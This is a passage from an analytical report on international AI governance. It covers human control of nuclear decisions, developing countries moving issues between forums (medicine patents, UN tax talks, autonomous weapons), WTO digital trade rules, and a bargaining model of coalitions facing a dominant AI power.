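| August 2022 | Britain, France and the United States commit to human control in a joint paper |
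| May 2024 | A US official urges China and Russia to make the same promise |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirm human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2025 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 80/23 |
| February 2026 | India says that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" |
| 2026 | Russia and the United States describe their policies in reports for a review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
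| November 2026 | By the US account, Presidents Trump and Xi agree on human involvement in military decisions made with AI |

The United States had adopted the principle at least three years before the Assembly voted, so the resolution cannot have persuaded it. Silicon UK's *US Urges No AI Control Of Nuclear Weapons* describes Washington's 2024 appeal to China and Russia to do the same. China, which had long resisted talks on nuclear arms, affirmed the principle six months later. The Assembly's members then noted the Biden-Xi affirmation in their resolution and urged other governments to make similar ones, so the majority took this norm from the dominant states.

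Those states also give up little by accepting the principle. No president wants to hand over the power to start a nuclear war, and each side gains if its rival keeps a person in charge. In late 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The Trump administration repeated the commitment in May 2026, although it had reversed its predecessor's support for the UN's work on military AI. The policy has probably become established within the state, since it survived the change of government, but it seems to come from the American military and Congress.

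A better case for the resolution's influence rests on what other states said afterwards. India had abstained, but it made a statement at a disarmament conference two months after the vote, and *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) finds the same basic conviction in the statement and the resolution. Russia's 2024 comments had dealt with human control of weapons in general, while its 2026 report said that human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". The Assembly had asked for statements of this kind. But the American appeal of 2024 could also explain Russia's statement, and India had little to give up. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, sees little sign that New Delhi plans to automate its nuclear command soon.

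The Trump-Xi understanding is even weaker evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is wider than the 2024 affirmation, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", without mentioning military operations. Bessent did not credit the UN, and he said the agreement would not affect the two countries'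 competition over AI. Washington had tightened its restrictions on chips for China four days earlier.

The Assembly asked for more than the powers had already promised each other. Biden and Xi's promise covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep it even if AI detected the supposed attack and ranked the responses, and a president had only a few minutes to approve one. The American, British and French commitment also covers actions critical to "informing" the decision, but none of the three has explained which actions those are. The European Leadership Network (2025), a security think tank, found that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty were considering AI for functions that might affect nuclear decisions directly or indirectly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure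 could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

The resolution would therefore have constrained a nuclear power if it had led one to publish what human control means in practice, or to abandon a planned system because it failed that standard. There is no public sign that any of them has done either. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the nuclear powers had no agreed definitions and were not discussing how to apply the principle.

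The vote may still be useful as a record. The 2024 affirmation was a short passage in an account of a meeting with a president who had two months left in office. The Assembly has now included it in a resolution that 118 states supported, which diplomats can quote if a later government tries to back away from the commitment. The parties to the nuclear ban treaty repeated the demand for human control at their conference in December 2026.

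The United States has so far preferred to discuss military AI outside the UN. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, American diplomats told the First Committee in October 2026 that the UN was not the right place to debate "superintelligence in the military domain", while the EU and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control. About a month later, by Bessent's account, Trump settled the same question with Xi, whose country has both nuclear weapons and AI models close to America's.

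## Moving an issue to a forum with more favourable rules

In October 2026, American diplomats told the First Committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military AI. This is a familiar tactic, which political scientists call forum-shopping. A government that expects to lose in one international body argues that the issue belongs in another, where the members or the voting rules suit it better. Developing countries do it too, and have done it long enough to have results on three subjects: patents on medicines, the taxation of multinational companies and autonomous weapons.

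### How a move works

A coalition usually changes forum after losing an argument in a body that stronger states dominate, or because it has no seat there. It takes the issue to a body where each state has a vote, gets a text adopted, and then uses that text to reopen the argument in the first body. It returns because the first body often keeps the real power. For example, the World Trade Organization (WTO) can authorise trade sanctions against a member that breaks its rules, but the World Health Organization (WHO) cannot. Alternatively, a coalition can stay in the new body and write a treaty there.

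In *Regime Shifting* (2004), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued that changing forums helps weak states. Developing countries and campaigners could not rewrite the WTO's patent rules directly, so they took the subject to bodies dealing with biodiversity, farming, health and human rights. There they learned the subject, found allies and wrote norms that conflicted with the patent rules. They could then bring these norms back to the WTO. Helfer did not think every such move succeeds. Strong states may tolerate one because the new body is too weak to harm them.

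Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that having many overlapping institutions mostly benefits powerful states. A strong state can choose narrow, single-issue bodies, where weak states have less chance to trade support on one subject for support on another. It can also leave a body that has become more responsive to its weaker members. Daniel Drezner reached a similar conclusion in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (2009). When several bodies produce conflicting rules, governments feel less bound by any of them, and keeping track of them all requires lawyers and experts, of whom rich states have more.

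The two sides agree on much of the history. Helfer's account includes the original move by the United States and Europe, which shifted patents from the UN's intellectual property agency to trade talks in the 1980s because developing countries were resisting them at the agency. The two sides disagree about what happens after a weak coalition wins the text it wants, and whether the strong state can move the issue again.

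### Medicines and patents

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, took effect in 1995. It required members to grant 20-year patents on medicines but gave poorer countries extra time to comply. By the late 1990s AIDS was killing millions of Africans, and the drugs that kept patients alive in rich countries cost more than $10,000 a year. When South Africa passed a law in 1997 to make cheaper medicines available, 39 drug companies took its government to court, and the US government put trade pressure on the country.

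Developing countries took the issue of drug patents to the WHO, whose members agreed in 1999 that it should study how trade agreements affect public health. In April 2001 the UN Commission on Human Rights approved a Brazilian resolution on access to AIDS drugs by 52 votes to none, with only the United States abstaining. The drug companies dropped their court case in South Africa the same month. In June the African Group got the WTO's own patent council to hold a special meeting on medicines.

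That November, in Doha, WTO ministers declared by consensus that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent members from taking measures to protect public health". They confirmed that each government may decide when to issue a compulsory licence, which lets someone other than the patent holder make a drug. The UN resolutions had helped, but rich countries also needed developing countries' consent to launch a new round of trade talks, after failing to launch one in Seattle in 1999. In October, during the anthrax attacks, the United States had also threatened to override a German company's patent on an antibiotic, which weakened its objections to others doing the same.

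Governments used the rights they had won under TRIPS. *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities* (Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues, 2018) lists 176 occasions between 2001 and 2016 on which 89 countries considered or invoked these rights, and they used them in most cases. In 2007 Brazil, which was paying $1.59 a pill for an AIDS drug, issued a compulsory licence and bought a generic version for about 45 cents.

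The United States reversed some of these gains through bilateral trade agreements, including with Jordan, Chile, Morocco and several Central American countries. Many of these agreements bar regulators for five years from using the original maker's trial data to approve a generic drug, even if no patent applies. Oxfam, a charity that campaigns on the issue, found in *All Costs, No Benefits* (2007) that this rule had kept generic competitors away from at least 79% of 103 unpatented medicines launched in Jordan since 2001. Drug companies dispute that such rules do much harm. The Doha Declaration is still in force, but developing countries won less when they returned to the WTO during the COVID-19 pandemic. India and South Africa asked for a broad suspension of patents in October 2020, and in June 2022 they got a narrow decision on vaccines alone.

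The case supports both sides of the academic dispute. The coalition changed how all WTO members could interpret a binding treaty, and this saved lives. The United States then negotiated with the same countries one at a time, outside the WTO.

### Tax

International tax rules determine which countries may tax a company that sells in many countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has long written most of these rules. Since 2016 it has let non-member countries join the talks, formally as equals, but Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka rejected the resulting 2021 deal.

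The African Group took the subject to the General Assembly in 2022. That December the Assembly agreed without a vote to ask the Secretary-General for a report. The report set out three options, two binding conventions and a non-binding framework. In November 2023 the African Group proposed a resolution choosing a framework convention, a treaty that sets general obligations and leaves details to later protocols.

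Britain proposed removing the word "convention" from the draft resolution, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions*. Its delegate called the proposal a historic step because it would still have given the UN its first mandate for talks between governments on international tax. Rich states were now willing to accept talks if they could avoid a treaty. The African Group refused, and the committee rejected Britain's amendment by 107 votes to 55 before passing the resolution. South Africa's delegate complained that "rich country clubs" had monopolised the rules. Switzerland's delegate warned that rules made by a simple majority would not be widely applied.

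The opposition then softened without turning into support:

| Second Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, to begin work on a convention | 125 | 48 | 9 |
| November 2024, to adopt its terms of reference | 125 | 9 | 46 |
| November 2026, on the continuing talks | 129 | 3 | 53 |

The number of states that declined to vote yes hardly changed across the three votes, at 57, 55 and 56. In effect, about 40 governments switched from voting no to abstaining, because the talks were going ahead and they wanted to influence them. At the 2024 vote, recorded in the United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*, the United States complained that the UN was duplicating negotiations elsewhere. In February 2025 its delegate walked out of the talks and invited others to follow, but none did. EconoTimes' *UN committee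 approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports that by November 2026 only Argentina and Israel voted with the United States. The European Union still had complaints about the draft, including that its description of the negotiators' work was not neutral.

Negotiators are due to send the Assembly the convention's final text in late 2027, together with two protocols. One covers tax disputes and the other covers the taxation of services sold across borders, which are often digital. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax American technology companies.

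The United States has done better at the OECD. In January 2026 the countries in the OECD's talks agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of a global minimum tax that most of those countries had accepted in 2021. Benvenisti and Downs would have expected this, because a strong state can win exceptions in one body while ignoring another. But the UN talks continued after the American walkout, and rich states that had tried to prevent them are now taking part. By the African Group's standards their participation is already a concession, though no company has yet paid more tax because of it.

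### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person's decision. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a proposal. More than 60 UN members have not joined and cannot take part in its decisions.

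In 2023 Austria and other states took the issue of lethal autonomous weapons to the General Assembly. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a ban, supported the move because every UN member could take part and the Assembly could consider topics it said the Geneva talks had neglected, including ethics, human rights and the danger of an arms race. Russia called the Geneva group the only suitable forum and opposed any binding treaty, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but said it would not support a process parallel to the Geneva talks.

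The Assembly's requests grew more ambitious each year:

| Date | Body | For, against, abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | First Committee | 164, 5, 8 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| December 2024 | Plenary | 166, 3, 15 | Consultations in New York in 2025 |
| December 2025 | Plenary | 164, 6, 7 | That the Geneva group finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations" |
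| October 2026 | First Committee | 163, 5, 9 | Negotiations on rules |

Klare, in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, describes the 2024 consultations as a way to speed up the Geneva talks. The purpose was the same in 2025, when resolution 80/57 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025) sent the subject back to Geneva, as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) explains. The majority wanted enough support to reopen the Geneva forum and was not trying to write a treaty in New York.

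The states behind the texts came from several regions, and the 21 that submitted the 2025 draft included Austria, Brazil, Ireland, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that in September 2026 Algeria called for binding rules on behalf of African states, and Brazil did so on behalf of 47 states. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the text that the Geneva expert group agreed the same month. On 29 October the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against negotiations. A French analyst quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'* called China's abstention "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

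The parties to the Geneva convention met from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Seven of them, including Brazil, Mexico and Panama, proposed opening negotiations. The United States offered five years of talks on optional guidelines, and Russia delayed the start by objecting to the agenda, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). States that had never joined the convention could not negotiate. Egypt's delegates shouted at the conference president about this exclusion on the last day, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

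The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former nuclear inspection official, who said that the word "negotiate" was missing and that Russia had insisted on dropping a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". An expert group will recommend whether the result should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Campaigners called the mandate watered down (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

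The Assembly's votes may have helped a little. The Geneva group previously had to work out elements of a possible agreement, and now it has to produce the agreement. But three years of majorities above 160 did not overcome the veto or lead any military to give up a weapon, and the United States moved from a yes in 2023 to a no in 2026.

The majority could still leave Geneva, as states have done before. When the same convention's parties failed to open talks on cluster munitions in 2006, Norway invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and this Oslo Process produced a treaty in 2008. Rauf thinks a similar process for autonomous weapons depends on whether the next two years produce anything. The cluster munitions treaty reduced American manufacturers' business, but the United States and Russia never joined it, and Washington sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023. An autonomous weapons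 treaty without the main makers of those weapons would probably also work slowly and partially. It would face a harder problem too, because small drones are much easier to build or convert than cluster bombs.

### Where AI is negotiated

Governments already discuss AI in many places, with very different rules about who decides:

| Forum | Who takes part | Main result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven rich democracies | Voluntary code of conduct for developers, 2023 |
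| OECD | 38 mostly rich members; others may sign up | AI Principles, 2019, revised 2024 |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states, plus 11 others in the talks | Binding convention on AI and human rights, 2024 |
| AI summits | Governments and companies the host invites | Non-binding declarations since 2023 |
| UNESCO | 194 members, one vote each | Recommendation on AI ethics, 2021 |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | 194 members, one vote each | Voluntary technical standards |
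| General Assembly | 193 members, one vote each | Resolutions, the Panel and the Dialogue |

The only binding text in the table came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay joined its negotiations, but no African state did. Other countries can join the finished convention but cannot easily change it. The convention is also less strict than its binding status suggests, since each government may choose whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way. The United States took part in the talks and signed in September 2024, under President Biden.

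The forums that include every developing country have produced non-binding texts. Benvenisti and Downs describe this pattern, though here it may result less from design than from the difficulty of getting 193 governments to accept a treaty. The African Union has used UNESCO's recommendation, but the United States leaves UNESCO at the end of December 2026, so moving the issue there now would leave out the state that the coalitions most want to influence.

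The AI summits are less exclusive than the G7. Britain invited Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil, India and China to the first summit in 2023, and India hosted the fourth in February 2026. A developing country that hosts can set the agenda, as India did, but the next host can drop that agenda. Each government also decides for itself whether to sign a summit's declaration. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed, while the United States and Britain declined without having to block a consensus or lose a vote.

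At the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, developing countries have enough votes to pass standards. These are voluntary, but a ministry without its own engineers may copy them into its purchasing rules. Chinese companies actively help write them, so a larger role for the ITU in AI would probably help China as well as the poorer members.

The ITU has already tried to settle a related dispute by majority, with poor results. When its members negotiated new telecommunications rules in Dubai in 2012, some governments, including Russia and China, wanted the rules to give states more say over the internet. Of the countries at the conference, 89 signed the treaty and 55 did not, including the United States and most of Europe. The majority had chosen a forum where it could win, but the internet went on running much as before because the companies and technical bodies that ran it were outside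 the ITU.

A coalition faces the same difficulty with AI. The medicines campaign had a treaty to reinterpret, and the weapons campaign had a convention to reopen. But no international body decides who may buy Nvidia's chips or what a model costs, so if developing countries pass a strong text in New York on access to computing power, they would have no other body to take it back to.

The new forums that China and the United States lead add to the burden that Drezner described. A foreign ministry with three people working on technology has to choose between meetings in New York, Geneva, Paris and Shanghai, while the United States and China can staff whichever meetings they consider worthwhile.

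### Digital trade and the veto at the WTO

The WTO's 166 members take decisions by consensus. The same requirement that protects Russia in Geneva therefore protects developing countries at the WTO, where they can block a new trade rule on digital products even if the United States strongly supports it.

In 1998 WTO members temporarily agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. Ministers extended the ban at successive conferences, while India, South Africa and Indonesia grew more reluctant. They argued that films, software and games that once crossed borders on taxable discs now arrive duty-free, mostly from rich countries. Rashmi Banga (2019), an economist at the UN's trade and development body, estimated in *Growing Trade in Electronic Transmissions* that developing countries were losing about $10 billion a year in possible revenue. OECD economists put the loss at less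 than 1% of those countries' customs revenue and argued that duties would fall mainly on their own consumers and small firms.

WTO members have never agreed what an electronic transmission is. The definition matters for AI because a subscription to a foreign chatbot, or pay-per-use access to a model, could count as one. If these are services instead, as many rich countries maintain, customs duties would not normally apply anyway.

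In Abu Dhabi in 2024, WTO ministers extended the ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions until their next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and agreed that it would then expire. The United States pressed for a permanent ban before that conference, but ministers meeting in Yaoundé in March 2026 did not reach the consensus needed to extend it, so it appears to have lapsed. Restoring it would take the consent of every member.

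A permanent WTO ban on customs duties on data transmissions is one of the few digital rules that developing countries have kept the United States from getting. The practical effect is still small, because charging duty on a stream of data is technically awkward and many governments have promised in regional or bilateral trade agreements not to do it. Indonesia went further than most in 2018, when it created a customs category for digital goods with a rate of zero. In July 2025, it promised to abolish the category and support the permanent ban in return for lower American tariffs. As with medicines, the United States used a bilateral deal to get a concession it could not get from developing countries as a group.

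The veto has limits at the WTO too. In 2024, about 80 members finished an agreement on electronic commerce that permanently bans customs duties on electronic transmissions among themselves. India and South Africa have blocked its addition to the WTO's rulebook, but they cannot stop the participating countries from following it. The agreement omits a clause that would have limited governments' power to demand a company's source code, after the United States stopped supporting such clauses in 2023. A regulator in Kenya or Indonesia that wants to inspect a foreign AI system therefore faces no WTO-wide limit on demanding its source code, though a bilateral trade agreement may contain one.

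### When moving has worked

Five conditions help to explain why the three older campaigns had such different results:

| Condition | Medicines | Tax | Autonomous weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new body can act over the dominant state's objection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the UN |
| Weaker states can use the result without the dominant state's cooperation | Yes, by licensing generic drugs | Partly, by taxing sales at home | Hardly | For data, purchasing and tax, but not for chips |
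| Strong states need the coalition's consent to something | Yes, a new trade round | Partly, since tax rules work best when most countries apply them | No | Mainly at the WTO |
| The coalition keeps to one specific demand for years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| The campaign has strong allies in rich countries | AIDS activists and doctors | Tax campaigners | The Red Cross and several European governments | Some researchers and campaigners |

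All three coalitions could win a vote, so that ability does not explain why some succeeded and others failed. The second condition seems to matter most. A health ministry that issues a compulsory licence needs a factory somewhere that will make the drug, and in 2001 Indian companies were ready to make it. Advanced chips have no comparable alternative supplier. Open-weight models are a closer match for generic drugs, but a country still needs chips to run them.

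The coalitions' AI texts also contain no demand as specific as those in the older campaigns. The African Group asked for a tax convention and kept asking when Britain offered something less. On AI, developing countries have asked for many things at once, so rich states can respond to whichever is easiest for them to grant. To repeat the tax campaign, a coalition would have to choose a demand that its own members could act on, such as common conditions for public purchases of AI.

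The tax talks may be the best forum for one such demand. The protocol on cross-border services could let a country tax what foreign companies earn there from AI subscriptions, even if they have no local office. Developing countries already have a majority in those talks, a drafting timetable and experienced negotiators. They may not all collect the tax, however, because each government would have to decide for itself whether the revenue was worth an American tariff.

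## Economic bargaining and how a dominant state can divide a coalition

Besides voting and changing forums, developing countries could try to make it harder for the United States to keep its lead in AI. Together they could restrict minerals, close markets, control data, tax AI services or stop cooperating against cross-border crime. Several governments have tried one of these measures in the past two years, mostly alone. Washington has usually responded by threatening individual countries or offering them something they want more than the group's demand.

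### What the coalitions could withhold or tax

Minerals are one possible source of bargaining power. The United States imports all of its gallium, a metal used in some high-performance chips, and buys 70% of its imported rare earths from China, according to *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold*. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) lists China as a major source for 14 of the 33 critical minerals for which the United States depends most on imports.

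Most developing countries only mine the ore, and China refines it. According to the IEA, an energy agency of mostly rich countries, the top refining country for each of the main energy minerals other than rare earths had an average share of 72% in 2025. That country is Indonesia for nickel and China for the rest. For the rare earths used in permanent magnets, the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* puts China's share at about 60% of mining, more than 90% of refining and almost 95% of magnet production.

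The Democratic Republic of Congo has tested what a mining country can achieve alone. In February 2025 the country, which mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, a battery metal, suspended exports. That October it replaced the ban with a quota. The price of cobalt rose from about $21,000 a tonne in early 2025 to $56,414 at the start of 2026, according to Investing News Network's *DRC Reinstates Export Ban to Boost Cobalt Prices* (2026). The price then fell because Chinese refiners filled the gap with Indonesian supplies, recycled batteries and their own stocks. On 30 November 2026 Congo suspended exports again.

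Congo's cobalt export restrictions raised its prices for a while, but they mainly hurt Chinese refiners and battery makers, not American AI companies. Indonesia, a fellow member of the G77, gained from Congo's restraint. Analysts quoted in Investing News Network's *Cobalt Market Forecast* (2026) expect Indonesia to produce about 55,000 tonnes in 2027, compared with the roughly 65,000 tonnes that Congo may export. A joint limit would be much harder to get around, but Indonesia would have to give up sales to make it work.

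Rich countries can also protect themselves with stockpiles. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost countries outside the dominant supplier less than $900 million a year. Building refineries elsewhere takes longer and costs 20% to more than 150% more, so a country that controls refining can do serious damage for several years. China's expanded rare earth curbs of October 2025, which it suspended a month later, could have put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk.

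Markets are a weaker source of leverage for now. OpenAI's head in India said the country has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other, but that turning them into paying subscribers is a challenge, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). That is roughly $1.5 billion of the $4.6 billion reported in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*, and most of it probably came from rich countries. Because developing countries supply many users but little income, closing their markets would mainly reduce American companies' future growth. Chinese competitors would gain that growth instead, which may worry Washington more than the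 lost sales.

American companies need local data mostly to serve local customers. An OpenAI executive said the company will add voice features in more Indian languages as training data becomes available (Abrar, 2026, *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji*). But Indian companies already license such data to OpenAI, and countries often share a language. If Kenya withheld Swahili recordings, a company could collect them in Tanzania.

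A tax would let developing countries keep using AI services and take a share of the revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax", a surcharge on AI use, which companies measure and bill in small pieces of text called tokens. At a 10% rate, a company that charges a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer uses the model, even if the model runs elsewhere. The tax would apply to final consumers but not to AI that a business buys to build its own service. It would rely on cloud companies to check the token counts, and the largest cloud companies are American.

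The tax would raise little at first. Less than 20% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from subscriptions. If that share was the same abroad, a 10% tax on subscriptions in every country outside the United States would have raised at most $30 million in total from Anthropic that year. The tax would raise far more as sales grow, and OpenAI has many more consumers. It could also provoke retaliation, and Irwin and colleagues discuss the objection that AI superpowers could veto it. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries adopt the tax as a coalition, which would make it harder to single out one country.

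Washington also needs help from other governments against drugs, migration and cybercrime, but a country that refuses alone is easy to punish. In January 2025 Colombia turned back two American deportation flights. Trump threatened a 25% tariff, rising to 50% within a week, and Colombia gave way the same day. Export controls on chips may give other countries more leverage, because smugglers send chips through third countries and American officials cannot inspect every port. Washington is paying for this help one country at a time. The State Department is funding a system to track shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports, according to Tanner and colleagues.

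### A simple model of threats and offers

A coalition's threat works only if the loss it can impose on the dominant state exceeds what that state gains by ignoring the threat, and if each member gains more by staying in the coalition than by taking a separate offer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten states demand cheaper and more secure access to AI. The dominant state would lose 200 by granting the demand. If it refuses, each member of the coalition can impose a loss of 26, for a total of 260, so the dominant state does better to concede.

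Each member values the concession at 7 but loses 3 in trade during the dispute, so staying in the coalition is worth 4. The dominant state can therefore win over a member with a separate offer worth 5. The figures in the table apply if the members who stay carry out the threat.

| States that take the offer | Loss imposed by the rest | Cost of the offers | Total cost of refusing | Cost of conceding | Best choice |
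|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 0 | 260 | 200 | Concede |
| Two | 208 | 10 | 218 | 200 | Concede |
| Three | 182 | 15 | 197 | 200 | Refuse |

The dominant state spends 15 to defeat a demand worth 70 to the ten members, because it only has to pay off enough of them, here three, to make the coalition's threat too small. If the other seven see that they will lose and give up, refusing the demand costs the dominant state nothing more.

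Mistrust further reduces the offer needed to draw a member away. A member who thinks the coalition has only an even chance of holding expects to gain 0.5 by staying (half of 7, minus the 3 in lost trade), so an offer of 1 would be enough. Some members may also leave in the hope of getting both the offer and the concession, since the other eight could still win if only two left.

A small penalty for leaving could keep the group together. If members could make anyone who left lose 2, the dominant state would have to offer more than 6 to each of three states. Those offers and the loss of 182 from the others would total more than 200, so the dominant state would do better to concede than to refuse. But the G77 and BRICS cannot fine their members, and neither has a fund to reward those who stay.

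The model leaves out threats by the dominant state, which deals with each country on trade, aid, security and technology at once and can link these issues. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites a formal model in which a dominant state coordinates its threats across economic relationships to extract concessions. A tariff threat works much like an offer, except that it lowers the value of staying in the coalition instead of raising the value of leaving.

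### Oil in 1973 and copper in 1975

The 1973 oil embargo is the strongest historical case for withholding. During that October's war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States, the Netherlands and later a few others. They wanted Israel to withdraw from the land it had occupied in 1967. World output fell by about 7.5% at the lowest point, and the price of a barrel rose from about $3 to $11.65 by January 1974.

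Importers could not replace that much oil quickly, so their loss was large, and exporters profited by staying in the embargo. Saudi Arabia sold less oil, but its oil revenue rose from about $4 billion in 1973 to more than $22 billion in 1974. Iraq refused to join the cuts, but the other exporters did not need it to.

The embargo had more effect on the importers that depended most on Arab oil than on the United States, its main target. In November 1973 the European Community called for an end to the occupation, and Japan made a similar statement two weeks later. The United States worked harder for a ceasefire and a limited Israeli pullback but kept supporting Israel. The Arab producers lifted the embargo in March 1974 without the full withdrawal they had demanded.

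The embargo also led importers to reduce their dependence on imported oil. They founded the International Energy Agency in 1974, built up emergency stocks, drilled in Alaska and the North Sea, and used less fuel. By 1985 the share of world oil produced by OPEC, the wider oil exporters' group, had fallen from about half to less than a third. The price rise also hit developing countries without oil, many of which belonged to the G77, which supported the producers.

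Copper exporters tried to do the same and failed. Chile, Peru, Zambia and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) had formed a council in 1967 and accounted for more than half of the world's copper exports. The price fell from about $1.40 a pound in April 1974 to under 60 cents by the end of the year. In response, the four countries agreed to cut exports by 10%, and then by 15% in 1975, but the price hardly recovered.

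Buyers had other suppliers, large amounts of scrap and, for some uses, aluminium. The four governments also needed the export earnings. Since the price did not rise, each lost money by keeping to the cut, and Chile raised its production again in 1976. The council went on meeting for years but never controlled the price.

Cobalt in 2025 fell somewhere between the two. Congo held a larger share of the cobalt market than the copper exporters did of theirs, and cobalt prices more than doubled, but buyers found substitutes within about a year.

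### How a growing lead changes the terms

If the dominant state pulls further ahead in AI, it may find substitutes faster. The IEA notes that investors are putting more venture capital into AI that could make finding and extracting minerals more efficient. If better substitutes reduce the loss each member can impose in the model from 26 to 21, ten states acting together can still impose 210, just enough to win. But if one leaves for an offer of 5, the dominant state loses only 194 by refusing the coalition's demand (189 imposed by the other nine, plus the 5 it offered). It therefore has to win over only one state instead of three.

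A lead in AI also makes separate offers more attractive. Serving one more government costs a company little compared with developing a leading model, but access may be worth a great deal to that government. An offer worth 12 to a member might cost the dominant state only 2, so a penalty of 2 for leaving the coalition would no longer keep anyone in.

The dominant state also has more to lose by conceding. If giving up part of its lead meant losing 300 instead of 200, even ten states that together could impose losses of 260 would fail to win the concession. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that other countries' leverage over the United States will shrink as it pulls ahead economically and militarily, so they should press their demands early. The argument concerns rich democracies such as Britain and Japan, but it applies even more to countries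 that have less to withhold.

But a larger lead could also frighten countries into acting together. *The Coalition*, by MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, lists rivals who cooperated against a common danger. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side against the Islamic State group in Iraq. In the model, if fear of being left behind doubled the value of the concession from 7 to 14, staying in the coalition would be worth 11 to each state. Buying off three states would then cost at least 33, and refusing would cost the dominant state 215, more than conceding.

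Countries that fear a dominant state also have less reason to trust a separate offer from it. A state that far outmatches the others can withdraw its offer later, and the American restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed customers how quickly that could happen. But the enemies in MIRI's examples were already attacking the countries that united against them. A state that dominates AI offers cheap services, investment and training, so each government can hope to be a favoured customer. So far, more countries have moved towards the leader than have united against it.

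### American countermoves in 2025 and 2026

Trump threatened BRICS with tariffs several times. In November 2024 he warned its members of 100% tariffs if they created a rival to the dollar. On 6 July 2025, as the group's leaders met in Rio, he threatened an extra 10% on any country that aligned itself with what he called its anti-American policies. He did not impose either tariff in 2025. But by the end of August most Brazilian and Indian goods faced tariffs of up to 50%. The official reasons were Brazil's prosecution of its former president and India's purchases of Russian oil.

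These threats seem to have made the group more cautious. In the main Rio declaration, the leaders criticised rising tariffs but did not name the United States. They also made no move towards a common currency, although India had already opposed one. Tariff pressure also cost developing countries tax revenue. India abolished its 6% levy on foreign companies' online advertising sales in April 2025, while it was negotiating a trade deal with Washington.

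The United States has also withdrawn from institutions where the coalitions are strong. In January 2026 Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them part of the UN. They included UNCTAD, where the G77 began, and the Economic Commission for Africa, which helped write the African Union's AI strategy. Developing countries rely on such bodies for research and expert staff that many of them cannot afford.

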